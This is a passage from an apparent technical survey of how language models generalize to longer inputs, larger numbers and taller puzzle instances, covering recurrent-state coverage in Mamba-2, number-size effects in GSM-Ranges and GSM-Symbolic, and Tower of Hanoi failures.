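where *x*ₜ is the new token in numerical form, *h*ₜ is the state, and *y*ₜ is the output that predicts the next token. *A*ₜ controls how much of the old state survives, *B*ₜ controls what the model adds, and *C*ₜ controls what it reads out. The state normally starts at zero. Layers of this kind, such as Mamba-2, now appear alongside attention in large hybrid models, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, point out.

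The input to each step is just the new token and the state, so earlier text can affect the output only through the state. The model applies the same function at the tenth token and the hundred-thousandth, and ordinary text looks much the same at both points. If predictions get worse with length, the state is the only part of the step input that can have changed much.

### States that training never reached

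In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) used perplexity to measure how well recurrent models predict text at each position. A perplexity of 10 means the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. They count a model as generalizing to longer text if its perplexity past the training length never rises above the lowest value it reached within that length. Several widely used recurrent models fail this test.

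The unexplored states hypothesis is a proposed explanation for these failures. A model's attainable states are those its update would produce if it ran indefinitely. According to the hypothesis, training on short sequences shows the model only some of these states. With enough training, the model overfits to those and performs poorly when a long sequence produces others.

In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the state nearly doubled between token 2,048, where training sequences ended, and token 8,192. The change came from a few heads, the separate blocks that make up the state, while most stayed stable. To see how this could happen, suppose a head keeps a fraction *a* of its old value at each token and adds 1. With *a* = 0.99, the value levels off near 100 within about 500 tokens, so training covers its whole range. With *a* = 0.9999, the value is 1,852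 after 2,048 tokens and 5,592 after 8,192, still rising toward 10,000.

The hypothesis also explains why training conditions matter. Models trained on shorter sequences failed sooner, and larger models needed longer training sequences to avoid failure. Training on more tokens also made the problem worse. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 model trained on 1,024-token sequences handled longer text at first, and failed only after about 13 billion tokens of training, 7.5 times the standard recommendation for its size. The early checkpoints had not seen the later states either, so unseen states cause harm only once the model is closely fitted to the states it has seen.

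A recurrent model can handle long text even when its state is large. After the most successful remedy below, the model did so with a larger state norm (overall size) than before at almost every position, but the state's distribution now stayed nearly constant past the training length.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also wanted to know how much a prediction depends on distant text. Effective Remembrance compares the model's prediction after a full sequence with its prediction after the same sequence without its first *t* tokens:

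EffRem(*t*) = *d*(prediction from tokens 0 to *T*, prediction from tokens *t* to *T*)

Here *d* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all possible next tokens, so it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones. In ordinary text, tokens thousands of places back should rarely matter. But in the largest Mamba-2 model tested, removing only the earliest tokens of an 8,192-token sequence changed the prediction substantially. The early text still strongly influenced the state, which interfered with the model's use of recent text.

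### Changing the starting state

If unfamiliar states cause the failure, showing the model those states in training should fix it, even if the training sequences stay short. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this by starting each training sequence from a state other than zero. They compared four kinds of starting state, training Mamba-2 models of three sizes for 100 more steps with each.

| Starting state in training | Effect on long text |
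|---|---|
| Random noise with the same spread everywhere | Slight gain at 370 million parameters, none at 780 million or 1.3 billion |
| Noise fitted to the mean and spread of each head's final states | Large gain at the two smaller sizes, failure at 1.3 billion |
| The final state of an unrelated sequence (State Passing) | Success up to 32,000 tokens at all three sizes |
| The final state of the previous chunk of the same text (truncated backpropagation through time) | Success up to 32,000 tokens at all three sizes |

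The models did better the closer their starting states were to states they could reach. Fitted noise matches each head's average and spread but draws every number independently. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect that it misses dependencies in the largest model's states. State Passing extended models from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 with 500 training steps, about 0.1% of the original training.

This is some of the best evidence that poor coverage causes failures of length generalization. The architecture and the length of the training sequences stayed the same. State Passing worked about as well as using consecutive chunks of one text, so the models did not need to see long documents. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) gave the largest Mamba-2 model about twice as much further training in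 the ordinary way, and it still found none of the facts hidden in 16,000-token texts.

State Passing does, however, expose the state to more than 2,048 tokens. Each sequence starts from a final state in the previous batch, which may have started from an earlier one. The state resets to zero with probability 0.1, so a chain lasts ten sequences on average, or about 20,000 tokens. Only about 0.15% of sequences would end a chain of 128,000 tokens or more. Success at that length therefore probably depended on the training's second effect, which was to stop the states from drifting. The method both broadened coverage and brought the model closer to having a closed set of states, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Fitted noise is the cleaner test because its starting states contain no text, and it worked on two of the three models.

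Other remedies don't change the starting state. Vasylenko and colleagues trained the same Mamba-2 model with dropout, which randomly blanks some of a network's internal values. When they applied it at the right point in each layer, the model found every hidden fact at 16,000 tokens. Dropout also helped transformers, which have no such recurrent state but got worse at long texts too as training went on. Overfitting to the training length therefore seems to be a more general problem that appears in recurrent models as unexplored states. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) gives a related explanation, that a model whose state is too large for its training length never has to learn to forget.

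Some recurrent models need no fix. In *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026), every recurrent model trained on 4,000-token sequences predicted text slightly better at 32,000 tokens than at 4,000. Others have a fault that broader training coverage would not fix. In *KDA+*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied a design called Gated DeltaNet-2, which erases old content by reading the state in one direction and subtracting in another. This mismatch can enlarge the state. In one failed run, the state overflowed at token 52,736 of a 64,000-token training sequence, so the failure occurred within the training length. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the sequence and added nothing to the state after the first 64 tokens, the state still grew. They changed the update so that erasing can never enlarge the state.

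### From predicting text to tracking a state

Good perplexity on long text is weak evidence about reasoning. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu point out that a model could achieve it by using only the last 2,000 tokens, so they also tested tasks that depend on distant text. After fine-tuning on 2,048-token sequences with fitted noise, a Mamba-2 model found a five-digit passkey in 256,000 tokens of filler every time. State Passing also improved answers to simple questions about facts scattered through long texts. Copying was harder, and small models trained to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens got 27% of characters right at length 300. State Passing raised this to 47%.

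Reasoning requires a model to update its state correctly many times, whereas finding a passkey only requires it to preserve one item. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark of long-context tasks, found that recent language models' recall stayed fairly stable between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, but their state tracking declined steadily.

State Passing is also harder to apply to reasoning. Almost any passage of ordinary text can serve as background to another, but the state left over from one problem is usually wrong for the next. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu had this problem with the passkey task, where they used fitted noise because an initial state that already contained a passkey might have been unsuitable. Splitting a long worked solution into chunks would supply suitable states, but the reduction argument is meant to remove the need for such solutions.

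A recurrent model's ability to track a state also depends on how it updates that state. In Mamba-2, *A*ₜ multiplies the old state by a number between 0 and 1, so stored values can shrink but can't change sign. Tracking parity requires a value that flips with each 1 in the input. Lahoti and colleagues let the update rotate the state, so a half turn can flip the sign. Their model solved synthetic arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

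A recurrent model can lose stored information too slowly for the loss to show on short problems. If each update shrinks a stored value by 1%, 85% of it remains after 16 steps but only 53% after 64. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) trained models on three state-tracking tasks at length 16 and tested them at up to 64. Recurrent networks that could carry the state forward exactly stayed above 96% accuracy at every length. Mamba and other models whose updates shrink the state fell to between 48% and 93% accuracy at length 64.

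The same difficulty arises when a model recurs over repeated passes through a problem instead of over tokens. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on problems with 2 to 10 swaps among five balls. The models made one pass per swap and did not write out intermediate states. The best reported model solved 99.4% of problems with 11 to 19 swaps and 35.1% with 20 to 40, but was close to chance beyond 40. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) attributes similar failures to hidden states that deteriorate with repeated updates and that the model does not reliably repair. Wang and colleagues found that training their looped models on every intermediate state was not enough for long lists. They also had to rescale the state to its original size after each pass.

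If a hidden state is slightly distorted, the distortion carries over to the next update. Writing the state as text, such as "CDBA", discards small errors because the model has to output definite letters. A recurrent model that writes out its steps could benefit from this if it can reread them.

### Reading and writing outside the model

A recurrent model retains information about earlier text, including its own output, only in its state. *To Infinity and Beyond* derives a limit from this. When the model starts its answer, all its information about the problem is in the state, so if its output is deterministic, it can give at most as many different answers as it has possible states. Longer sums have more possible answers, so a model with fixed memory must fail on most sums once they are long enough, however much reasoning it writes first. But even a small Mamba-2 model has more than two million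 numbers in its state, enough in principle for sums with millions of digits, so failures on much shorter sums must have another cause.

The limit disappears if the model can repeatedly use an external memory. The paper proves that, with suitable training data, a model of fixed size can then learn any computable task of this kind and solve arbitrarily large instances with high probability. The proof uses a tool that lets the model imitate a Turing machine, which has finitely many pairs of internal state and symbol. The learner in the proof memorizes what follows each pair and stops if it encounters a new one.

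This is the reduction argument with an explicit coverage assumption, that training includes every pair that matters at any size. The theorem doesn't establish how large the training problems must be for a new task.

In the experiments, small models, including the transformer Pythia, learned to use a tool from traces of a correct algorithm. For addition, the model keeps a pointer in each number, reads the digit at each pointer, writes their sum and the carry, and moves both pointers left. For the logic problems, which ask for the output of a network of AND and OR operations, the model searches the text for the variable it needs. The scores below are for the largest problem size at which each model scored at least about 5%, and come from the better of two runs after a search over training settings.

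| Task | Largest in training | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number × one digit | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | 79% at 20 digits |
| Number × two digits | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | 12% at 14 digits |
| Logic network | 10 nodes | 98% at 1,000 nodes | 5% at 1,000 nodes |

On addition, Mamba trained on five-digit sums scored perfectly on 1,000-digit ones, while the transformer didn't extrapolate. When Mamba had to predict what the tool would return instead of receiving it, it did poorly even on five-digit sums. With only one calculator call, it was perfect at five digits but hardly generalized to longer numbers. Mamba therefore needed repeated access to the digits. With that access, its state has to hold only the current digits, the carry and the place in the procedure.

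These models ran far past their training length without special starting states. This may be because each column of a long sum repeats the same cycle of reading, writing and moving, which could keep returning the state to values seen in training. Resetting the memory at each call has a similar effect in recursive programs. Measuring the state along a 1,000-digit sum would test whether the state does return to those values.

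The external memory must also be able to grow. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that tools with only a fixed number of states add essentially nothing to what a recurrent model can compute.

*To Infinity and Beyond* also trained models on attempts by an existing coding agent, rather than relying only on hand-written procedures. The task was to pass a missing variable through a chain of functions, each in its own file. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba and Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters on the agent's shorter successful attempts, from codebases of up to 16 files. Pythia did better on small codebases, with success rates above 90%, but Mamba kept more of its accuracy on codebases larger than any in training. Nobody had to specify the steps, but the researchers needed a reliable way to tell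 whether each attempt had fixed the code.

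## Larger numbers and unseen symbols

Solving a word problem takes two kinds of step, deciding what to calculate next and calculating it. Larger numbers make the calculation harder, partly because they allow longer carry chains. They shouldn't affect the decision, since "twice as many" calls for the same operation whether the story has 8 items or 8 million. But a language model's input for the decision step includes the numbers, so unfamiliar ones could lead it to choose the wrong operation.

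### Word problems with numbers in the millions

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with GSM-Ranges, which changes the numbers in questions from GSM8K. GSM8K is a set of school word problems in which 94.9% of the numbers are below 1,000. They picked 100 questions whose numbers had one or two digits and replaced those numbers at six levels. Level 1 keeps the number of digits the same, level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and each further level uses numbers ten times larger, up to 1 million to 10 million at level 6. The tool enlarges only one factor in each multiplication. At each level, nine models each answered 50 versions of every question, a total of 5,000 problems per model.

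In one original question, Judy teaches 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, and the task is to calculate her weekly earnings. At level 6, the solution plan is the same, but she teaches 3,124,213 classes every weekday and 7,832,129 on Saturday.

To find out which kind of step had failed, Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into Python code that kept the reasoning but left the arithmetic to the computer. If the code gave the right answer, the model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number. If not, they counted the failure as a logical error. They gave GPT-4o the numbers from the question but not the question itself, because it tended to repair faulty reasoning when it could see the full question. A manual check of 200 classifications found 197 correct.

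| Model | Logical errors, level 1 | Logical errors, level 6 | Calculation or copying errors, level 1 | Calculation or copying errors, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| WizardMath 7B | 8.1% | 19.1% | 4.1% | 42.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.3% | 43.3% | 9.3% | 42.0% |
| Mathstral 7B | 9.0% | 14.8% | 2.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 19.4% | 1.9% | 68.8% |
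| Phi-3 Mini | 7.7% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| o3-mini (100 problems per level) | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The rise in logical errors is more surprising than the rise in calculation errors, because the plan for solving the problems stayed the same. In one level-6 problem, a friend gives Laurel 8,852,986 baby outfits, she receives twice that many at a party, and her mother gives her 5,309,889 more. One model doubled the first number correctly and added the mother's gift, but left out the friend's outfits.

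Some of the rise in logical errors could come from the grading. If GPT-4o sometimes mistook calculation errors for logical ones, logical errors would seem to increase as calculation errors became more common. Llama's results limit how much this can explain. Its calculation errors rose by 67 points and its logical errors by only 5, so at most about 7% of its extra errors were calculation errors graded as logical. At the same rate, misgrading would account for about 3 points of the 11-point rise in WizardMath's logical errors.

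The stories are a more serious problem, because they become absurd as the numbers grow. If a story has someone teaching three million dance classes a day, a model may go wrong because the situation makes no sense. Stories in which millions are normal, such as ones about national budgets, would help separate the effect of the number from the effect of the story.

Gemma 2 2B was less likely to use the right logic when the numbers were larger, but it could usually still find it given more attempts. With one attempt per problem, it used the right logic on 74 of 100 problems at level 1 and 59 at level 6. With 48 attempts, it used the right logic at least once on 92 problems at level 1 and 94 at level 6. The two most capable models made hardly any more logical errors as the numbers grew, though o3-mini wrote about twice as much text per problem at level 6 as at level 1.

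### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made much smaller changes in a better-known experiment, *GSM-Symbolic*. They wrote 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

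That conclusion requires ruling out arithmetic as the cause. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that they had kept the numbers within a range that models could handle. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, was almost perfect at adding numbers of up to four digits. When they checked the equations in its written solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But over four calculations, that small difference lowers the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would explain about 2 points of the model's 8-point drop.

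Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. Their analysis accounted for some questions being harder than others and for variants of the same question not being independent. Only 8 models showed a significant change, even before correction for running 20 tests. Mirzadeh and colleagues had answered earlier critics by arguing that anyone who really understands a question should solve every renamed version of it, so ordinary assumptions about chance don't apply. They accepted that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions.

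Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured the digit load of a question as

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

where the sum runs over all the whole numbers written as numerals in the question. Each extra digit adds about 1. Judy's original question has a load of 4.0 and its level-6 version 16.3. A higher load predicted lower accuracy in four of the eight models. With the load held constant, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant in three of those four, or in one other model.

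In both studies, number size affected some models much more than others, and a lower score on changed word problems did not necessarily mean worse logic. Their results seem to conflict on whether number size still matters when code handles the arithmetic. When Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to answer in Python code, number size no longer had a significant effect, but Shrestha and colleagues still found more logical errors after code had corrected the calculations.

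The number ranges may explain part of this, since most final answers in GSM-Symbolic have fewer than five digits. Mathstral 7B was fully or partly immune to number size on GSM-Symbolic, but its logical errors rose by 6 points in GSM-Ranges. The way the two studies used code also matters. In GSM-Ranges, the model wrote out a full solution, including the large intermediate results, and GPT-4o then turned it into code. In the re-evaluation, the model wrote the code itself using named variables, so it never had large intermediate results in the text when choosing its next operation.

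### Tokens, rare values and competing work

One possible cause is tokenization. Models process long numbers in pieces, and a tokenizer that takes three digits at a time from the left would split 3124213 into 312, 421 and 3. The piece 312 then represents 3,120,000 rather than 312. Longer numbers also have more pieces to keep in order. Copying errors are useful evidence because copying needs no arithmetic. In samples of 100 solutions by Qwen 2.5 7B, Shrestha and colleagues found none with a miscopied number at level 4, two at level 5 and four at level 6. Five of the nine models made no such errors in their samples, so miscopying explains little of the overall decline.

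Large values are also rare in training text. A model can memorize the products of small numbers, but there are about 81 trillion pairs of seven-digit numbers, so multiplying those requires a general method. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that small Qwen2.5 models did clearly better on multiplications that appear in a text corpus. Larger models' accuracy depended less on whether a multiplication appeared there, and their mistakes looked more like slips in long multiplication, such as being off by exactly 10 or 20.

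In GSM-Ranges, logical errors rose more between levels 1 and 3 than between levels 3 and 6 in all nine main models. The rarity of larger numbers could explain this pattern. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that numbers beyond a few digits are all about equally unfamiliar. Calculation errors kept rising up to level 6, as expected if each extra digit adds another chance of a mistake.

A third possibility is that models calculate less accurately when they have other work to do in the same step. Shrestha and colleagues took the calculations that models had got wrong inside word problems and gave them to the models again on their own. Most models then got most of them right. Llama 3.2 3B appears to have failed again on only 127 of 1,480 calculations from level 2. But this test includes only calculations that models had already got wrong, and they would get some of those right after any change of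 wording. Repeating the test on calculations that models had got right would show how much of the gain comes from isolating the calculations.

In the re-evaluation, Llama 3 8B often left the answer blank when it had to follow an unfamiliar format while solving the problem. Długosz and colleagues compare this to dual-task interference in psychology, where people perform worse when they do two tasks at once. However, number size had no significant effect on that model, so the result shows competition between following a format and solving the problem, not between calculation and planning.

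### Letters that training left out

Even the largest numbers in GSM-Ranges consist of familiar digits, and nobody outside the companies that trained these models knows exactly which numbers the models saw in training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* avoids both limitations by training models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy. The models learn two operations on short strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. A typical problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string.

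The models got every problem right on strings like those in training. Models trained on the letters A to M got none right when the strings used N to Z. Models trained on strings of four letters got none right on strings of three or five. Accuracy also fell to zero when the letters were familiar but came in new orders.

One failed problem applies F2 and then F1 to NNNQ. The correct intermediate string is NNQN and the correct answer is AADA, but the model wrote AACE and then NNPR. Its first step was wrong and brought it back to letters from the range it had trained on, whereas errors usually take a model to less familiar states. Its second step was correct for AACE, since F1 turns A into N, C into P and E into R.

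F2 is a fairer and more informative test than F1 because it moves letters regardless of which letters they are. For F1, seeing A turn into N doesn't establish what N turns into without the added information that the alphabet has 26 letters in a fixed order and that F1 wraps around. A model trained from scratch on half the alphabet doesn't have that information. The letters N to Z weren't entirely new to the model, since F1 produces them from A to M, but it had apparently learned to move only particular letters.

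The model fails differently on longer strings. When applying F1 and then F2 to IGLLQ, it wrote TYYV instead of TYYDV. The answer omits only the D and is the same length as the answers in training. Training on a mix of text lengths improved results on new lengths.

The paper explains such failures with a bound on test error:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + sampling error

*B* is the largest possible error on one problem. Δ measures how much the distributions of training and test problems differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Four-letter and five-letter strings never overlap, so Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2*B*, which is higher than any possible error. The bound therefore allows complete failure but does not predict it. Δ is also 1 between sums of up to seven digits and sums of 30 digits, yet Xiao and Liu's tagged model solved the longer sums, whose steps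 were familiar.

### Small models and large ones

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that we can learn little about real reasoning models from the experiment. The version Goedecke discusses used a model with about 600,000 parameters, which may be too small to break a learned sequence into its parts. Goedecke also argues that applying fixed operations is computation, while reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning bad ones. The second objection matters less here because the reduction argument is about repeating a fixed step.

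The current version of the paper partly answers the objection about size. It reports similar results for models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and it also tests two fine-tuned pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B. After fine-tuning on problems with two operations, both pretrained models solved all such problems, but none with one operation and at most 0.26% of those with three. On new combinations of familiar operations, Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%.

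But the fine-tuning may have caused these failures. It used 24,000 updates of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples in one narrow format, which is enough to teach a flexible model that every solution has two steps. The reported tests on the pretrained models also did not include unseen letters or longer strings. In Xin's experiments, another version of Qwen3-14B handled far longer lists of swaps than those in its prompt's examples. GPT-4o's stable logic in GSM-Ranges is also evidence against extending the DataAlchemy results to all large models.

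DataAlchemy is better evidence about what models learn from narrow data alone. But models quickly learned a combination of operations they had previously failed on when the missing kind of problem made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. This resembles priming in arithmetic and has the same drawback.

### Leaving steps out

Training on more detailed solutions can also reduce the effect of a shift. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues compared models trained on answers alone with models trained on complete written solutions. One task was to count the paths through a row of positions, some blocked, using jumps of one, two or three places. On unfamiliar lengths, training on complete solutions raised accuracy from 21% to 81%. On another task, finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, it raised accuracy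 from 14% to 75%.

More data did not make up for missing steps. Models trained only on answers stayed at about 30% accuracy on the unfamiliar lengths, even with 10 million examples. Accuracy also fell as more steps were left out at random. This supports the idea that a hard problem is easier when each written step is small enough to be familiar. However, random gaps also make a solution inconsistent, since the model has to make a small step in one place and a large one in another. The experiment is therefore better evidence about complete solutions than about the best step size.

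The unfamiliar lengths fell between the training lengths. For path counting, the training lengths were 20 and 40 positions and the test length was 30. For subsequences, the training lists had 4 or 16 numbers and the test lists had 10. The results show that written steps help a model handle lengths between those it trained on, which is easier than handling longer ones.

In a third task, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, Phi-3.5-mini, to recover equations from observed values and use them to calculate new ones, then tested it on problems with different numbers of variables and equations. For one such change, repeating the relevant information just before each step raised accuracy from 13% to 95%. Accuracy on the training problems also rose, from 44% to 97%, so the repetition made the task easier in general as well as helping with the shift.

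### Many-digit arithmetic without tools

Leading models also calculate much more accurately when they write out steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested several of them, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right at its highest reasoning setting and 14.2% at its lowest. Its addition scores at those settings were 98.4% and 76.6%. Longer reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro less, raising its multiplication score from 20.6% to 42.2%.

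Newer models need fewer written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.2 got 33.2% of four-digit multiplications right without visible reasoning, and GPT-5.5 got 98.5%. But small models trained in the standard way still do poorly. *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* (UChicago News) describes transformers with up to 12 layers that got less than 1% of such products right because they had not learned to store partial results and retrieve them later.

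Some recent models can also multiply longer numbers. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* scores a problem's difficulty as its total number of digits times its number of non-zero digits, and finds that accuracy is often close to zero above 100. Multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros scores exactly 100. But in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 passed every multiplication in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test whose hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, scores 324 on the same measure. No model had solved that problem in May 2025.

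The test is small, and numbers as regular as these are more likely than random ones to appear in training text. Correct answers on random nine-digit products would be better evidence that the models have a general method. Testing whether they apply it equally well at every length would also require much longer products, with a score for each written step.

### What a calculator removes and what it leaves

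GSM-Ranges separates errors of logic from errors of calculation, so it also provides an estimate of how much a calculator could help. Llama 3.2 3B answered 83.6% of problems correctly at level 1 and 11.8% at level 6. With every calculation corrected, it would have scored 85.5% and 80.6%, which would remove almost all of the decline. WizardMath 7B fell from 87.8% to 38.4% between the same levels. With its calculations corrected, it would still have fallen 11 points, from 91.9% to 80.9%.

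These estimates slightly overstate how much an ordinary calculator would help, because the grading also corrected miscopied numbers. A calculator returns the wrong result if the model enters 13,337,042 instead of 1,337,042. The estimates may also be too low in another respect, because the models chose each operation based on their own intermediate results, some of which were wrong. Correct results might have led to better choices.

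Writing code exposes a model to fewer large numbers than calling a calculator at every step, because the model doesn't read the intermediate results. A model that writes `total = weekday * 5 + saturday` never sees the value of `total`, so the rest of its solution can look the same for 8 classes as for 8 million. The model still has to copy the large values from the question and assign them to the right variables. It also has to choose the operations, and if it adds the tadpoles hiding under a rock when it should subtract them, the program's answer will be wrong even though its arithmetic is correct.

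## Taller stacks in Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi

Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, two old puzzles in which only the top item of a stack can move, have become standard tests for language models. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges lettered blocks into given piles, one block at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a pile of disks from one of three pegs to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

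In the Tower of Hanoi, the rule for choosing a move doesn't depend on the number of disks. One standard procedure for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. To follow it, a solver needs to know whether the smallest disk moved last time, which peg it is on and, for the second kind of move, which of the other two pegs has the smaller top disk. That makes nine possible cases. Eight of them occur in a four-disk puzzle and all nine in a six-disk puzzle, so a 20-disk puzzle has no new cases.

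A language model, however, receives each pile as a list. With 20 disks, it may have to find the top disk at the end of a list of 15, then copy the list with one disk added or removed. It also has to compare disk numbers that don't occur in small puzzles. The rule for each step is the same, but the input is unfamiliar. Taller puzzles also usually take more moves, so a failure may instead come from accumulated small errors, a limit on the length of the answer, or a wrong plan.

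### Worked examples for Blocksworld

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether a few worked examples in the prompt could teach a model to build taller stacks. In the main comparison, every block started on the table and the goal was a single stack. The goal stacks had 3 to 20 blocks, while those in the examples for this kind of problem had two or three. The prompts ranged from general advice for any problem to a procedure specific to this kind. Each score is the share of the 261 problems that the model solved.

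| Prompt | Where the advice applies | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | – | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | Any problem | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that justify each move and give the new state | Any formal planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples that unstack everything, then rebuild | Any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
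| Examples that stack blocks from the table | Only problems of this kind | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

With each of these prompts, accuracy fell steeply as the goal stack grew taller than those in the examples. Models did better with a fifth prompt, for goals in alphabetical order, where they only had to keep adding the next letter.

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns in the examples, not learning a procedure. The table supports only part of this conclusion. The general method of unstacking everything and rebuilding raised GPT-4's score almost as much as the specialized one, and Claude 3 Opus did better with the general method. The study scored whole plans instead of single moves, so a model with the wrong plan would get the same score as one that had the right plan but lost its place in a long description of the goal.

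These models are long out of date. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on standard benchmarks. It also reports that they produced valid Blocksworld plans for up to 477 blocks and plans of up to 1,194 steps. Those figures come from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), where 477 blocks is the size of the largest task in the test set and 1,194 steps appears to be the length of the longest plan that LAMA found. They don't establish that a language model solved the largest task. Still, matching LAMA on tasks of this size is a large improvement over failing after a handful of blocks.

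### Easy steps inside longer problems

Stechly and colleagues also gave GPT-4-Turbo three simpler tasks. In the first, it followed a coin through a series of flips. With worked examples, its accuracy was 100% up to four steps and first fell below 90% at 31. Small errors adding up would be enough to explain this drop, since an error rate of about 0.4% per step would produce it.

The second task was to join the last letters of a list of words. Worked examples raised overall accuracy from 10% to 51%, but they helped less as the lists got longer. The answers to longer lists still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. The model could evidently take the last letter of a word, so it was probably losing track of its position in the list. Models that track permutations have similar trouble finding the next action.

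The third task comes closest to testing nesting depth. The model had to simplify expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), working outwards from the innermost brackets. Every intermediate result was a single digit from 1 to 9, so only 118 operations were possible. Five models, including GPT-4-Turbo, got all 118 right when asked about them one at a time. But with worked examples, GPT-4-Turbo solved about half of the full expressions, and its accuracy fell as the expressions got larger.

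Stechly and colleagues take this as proof that accumulated errors can't be the cause. But their check leaves out much of the step, because in a nested expression the model also has to find the innermost brackets, put the result in the right place and copy everything else. A single-step test would supply an expression correctly simplified partway and ask for the next line. Depth also rises with length in these expressions. Comparing deeply nested expressions with flatter ones that contain the same number of operations would separate the two effects.

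### The collapse on taller towers

The best-known dispute about these puzzles began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested models that reason at length before answering. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and none with nine. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were far below their output limit.

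A small, constant error rate per move would also produce a sudden collapse like this one, which the researchers saw as a fundamental limit on reasoning. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of a flawless run. If accuracy is 90% at one size, it becomes 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% at the next five. DeepSeek-R1's results fit this pattern, because a 3% success rate would produce, on average, fewer than one success in 25 runs.

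The position of the first mistake fits a constant error rate less well. If the rate were constant, adding disks wouldn't make mistakes more likely in the first 50 moves. Claude's first mistake typically came around move 100 with ten disks, but in some runs with 12 disks it came before move 50. This is weak evidence, from few runs, that either the moves get harder in taller puzzles or the model changes its approach.

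Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. The algorithm should have helped if the models had failed only because they didn't know how to solve the puzzle. This result is good evidence that a wrong plan is not the main cause of failure in the Tower of Hanoi.

The algorithm was recursive, though. To move *n* disks, it first moves *n* − 1 of them out of the way, which means first moving *n* − 2, and so on. A model that follows it has to keep track of a stack of up to *n* unfinished calls, which the alternating procedure with nine cases doesn't require. Shojaee and colleagues got the same result on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, but the algorithm for that puzzle was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find the right moves itself.

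### Limits on output and impossible puzzles

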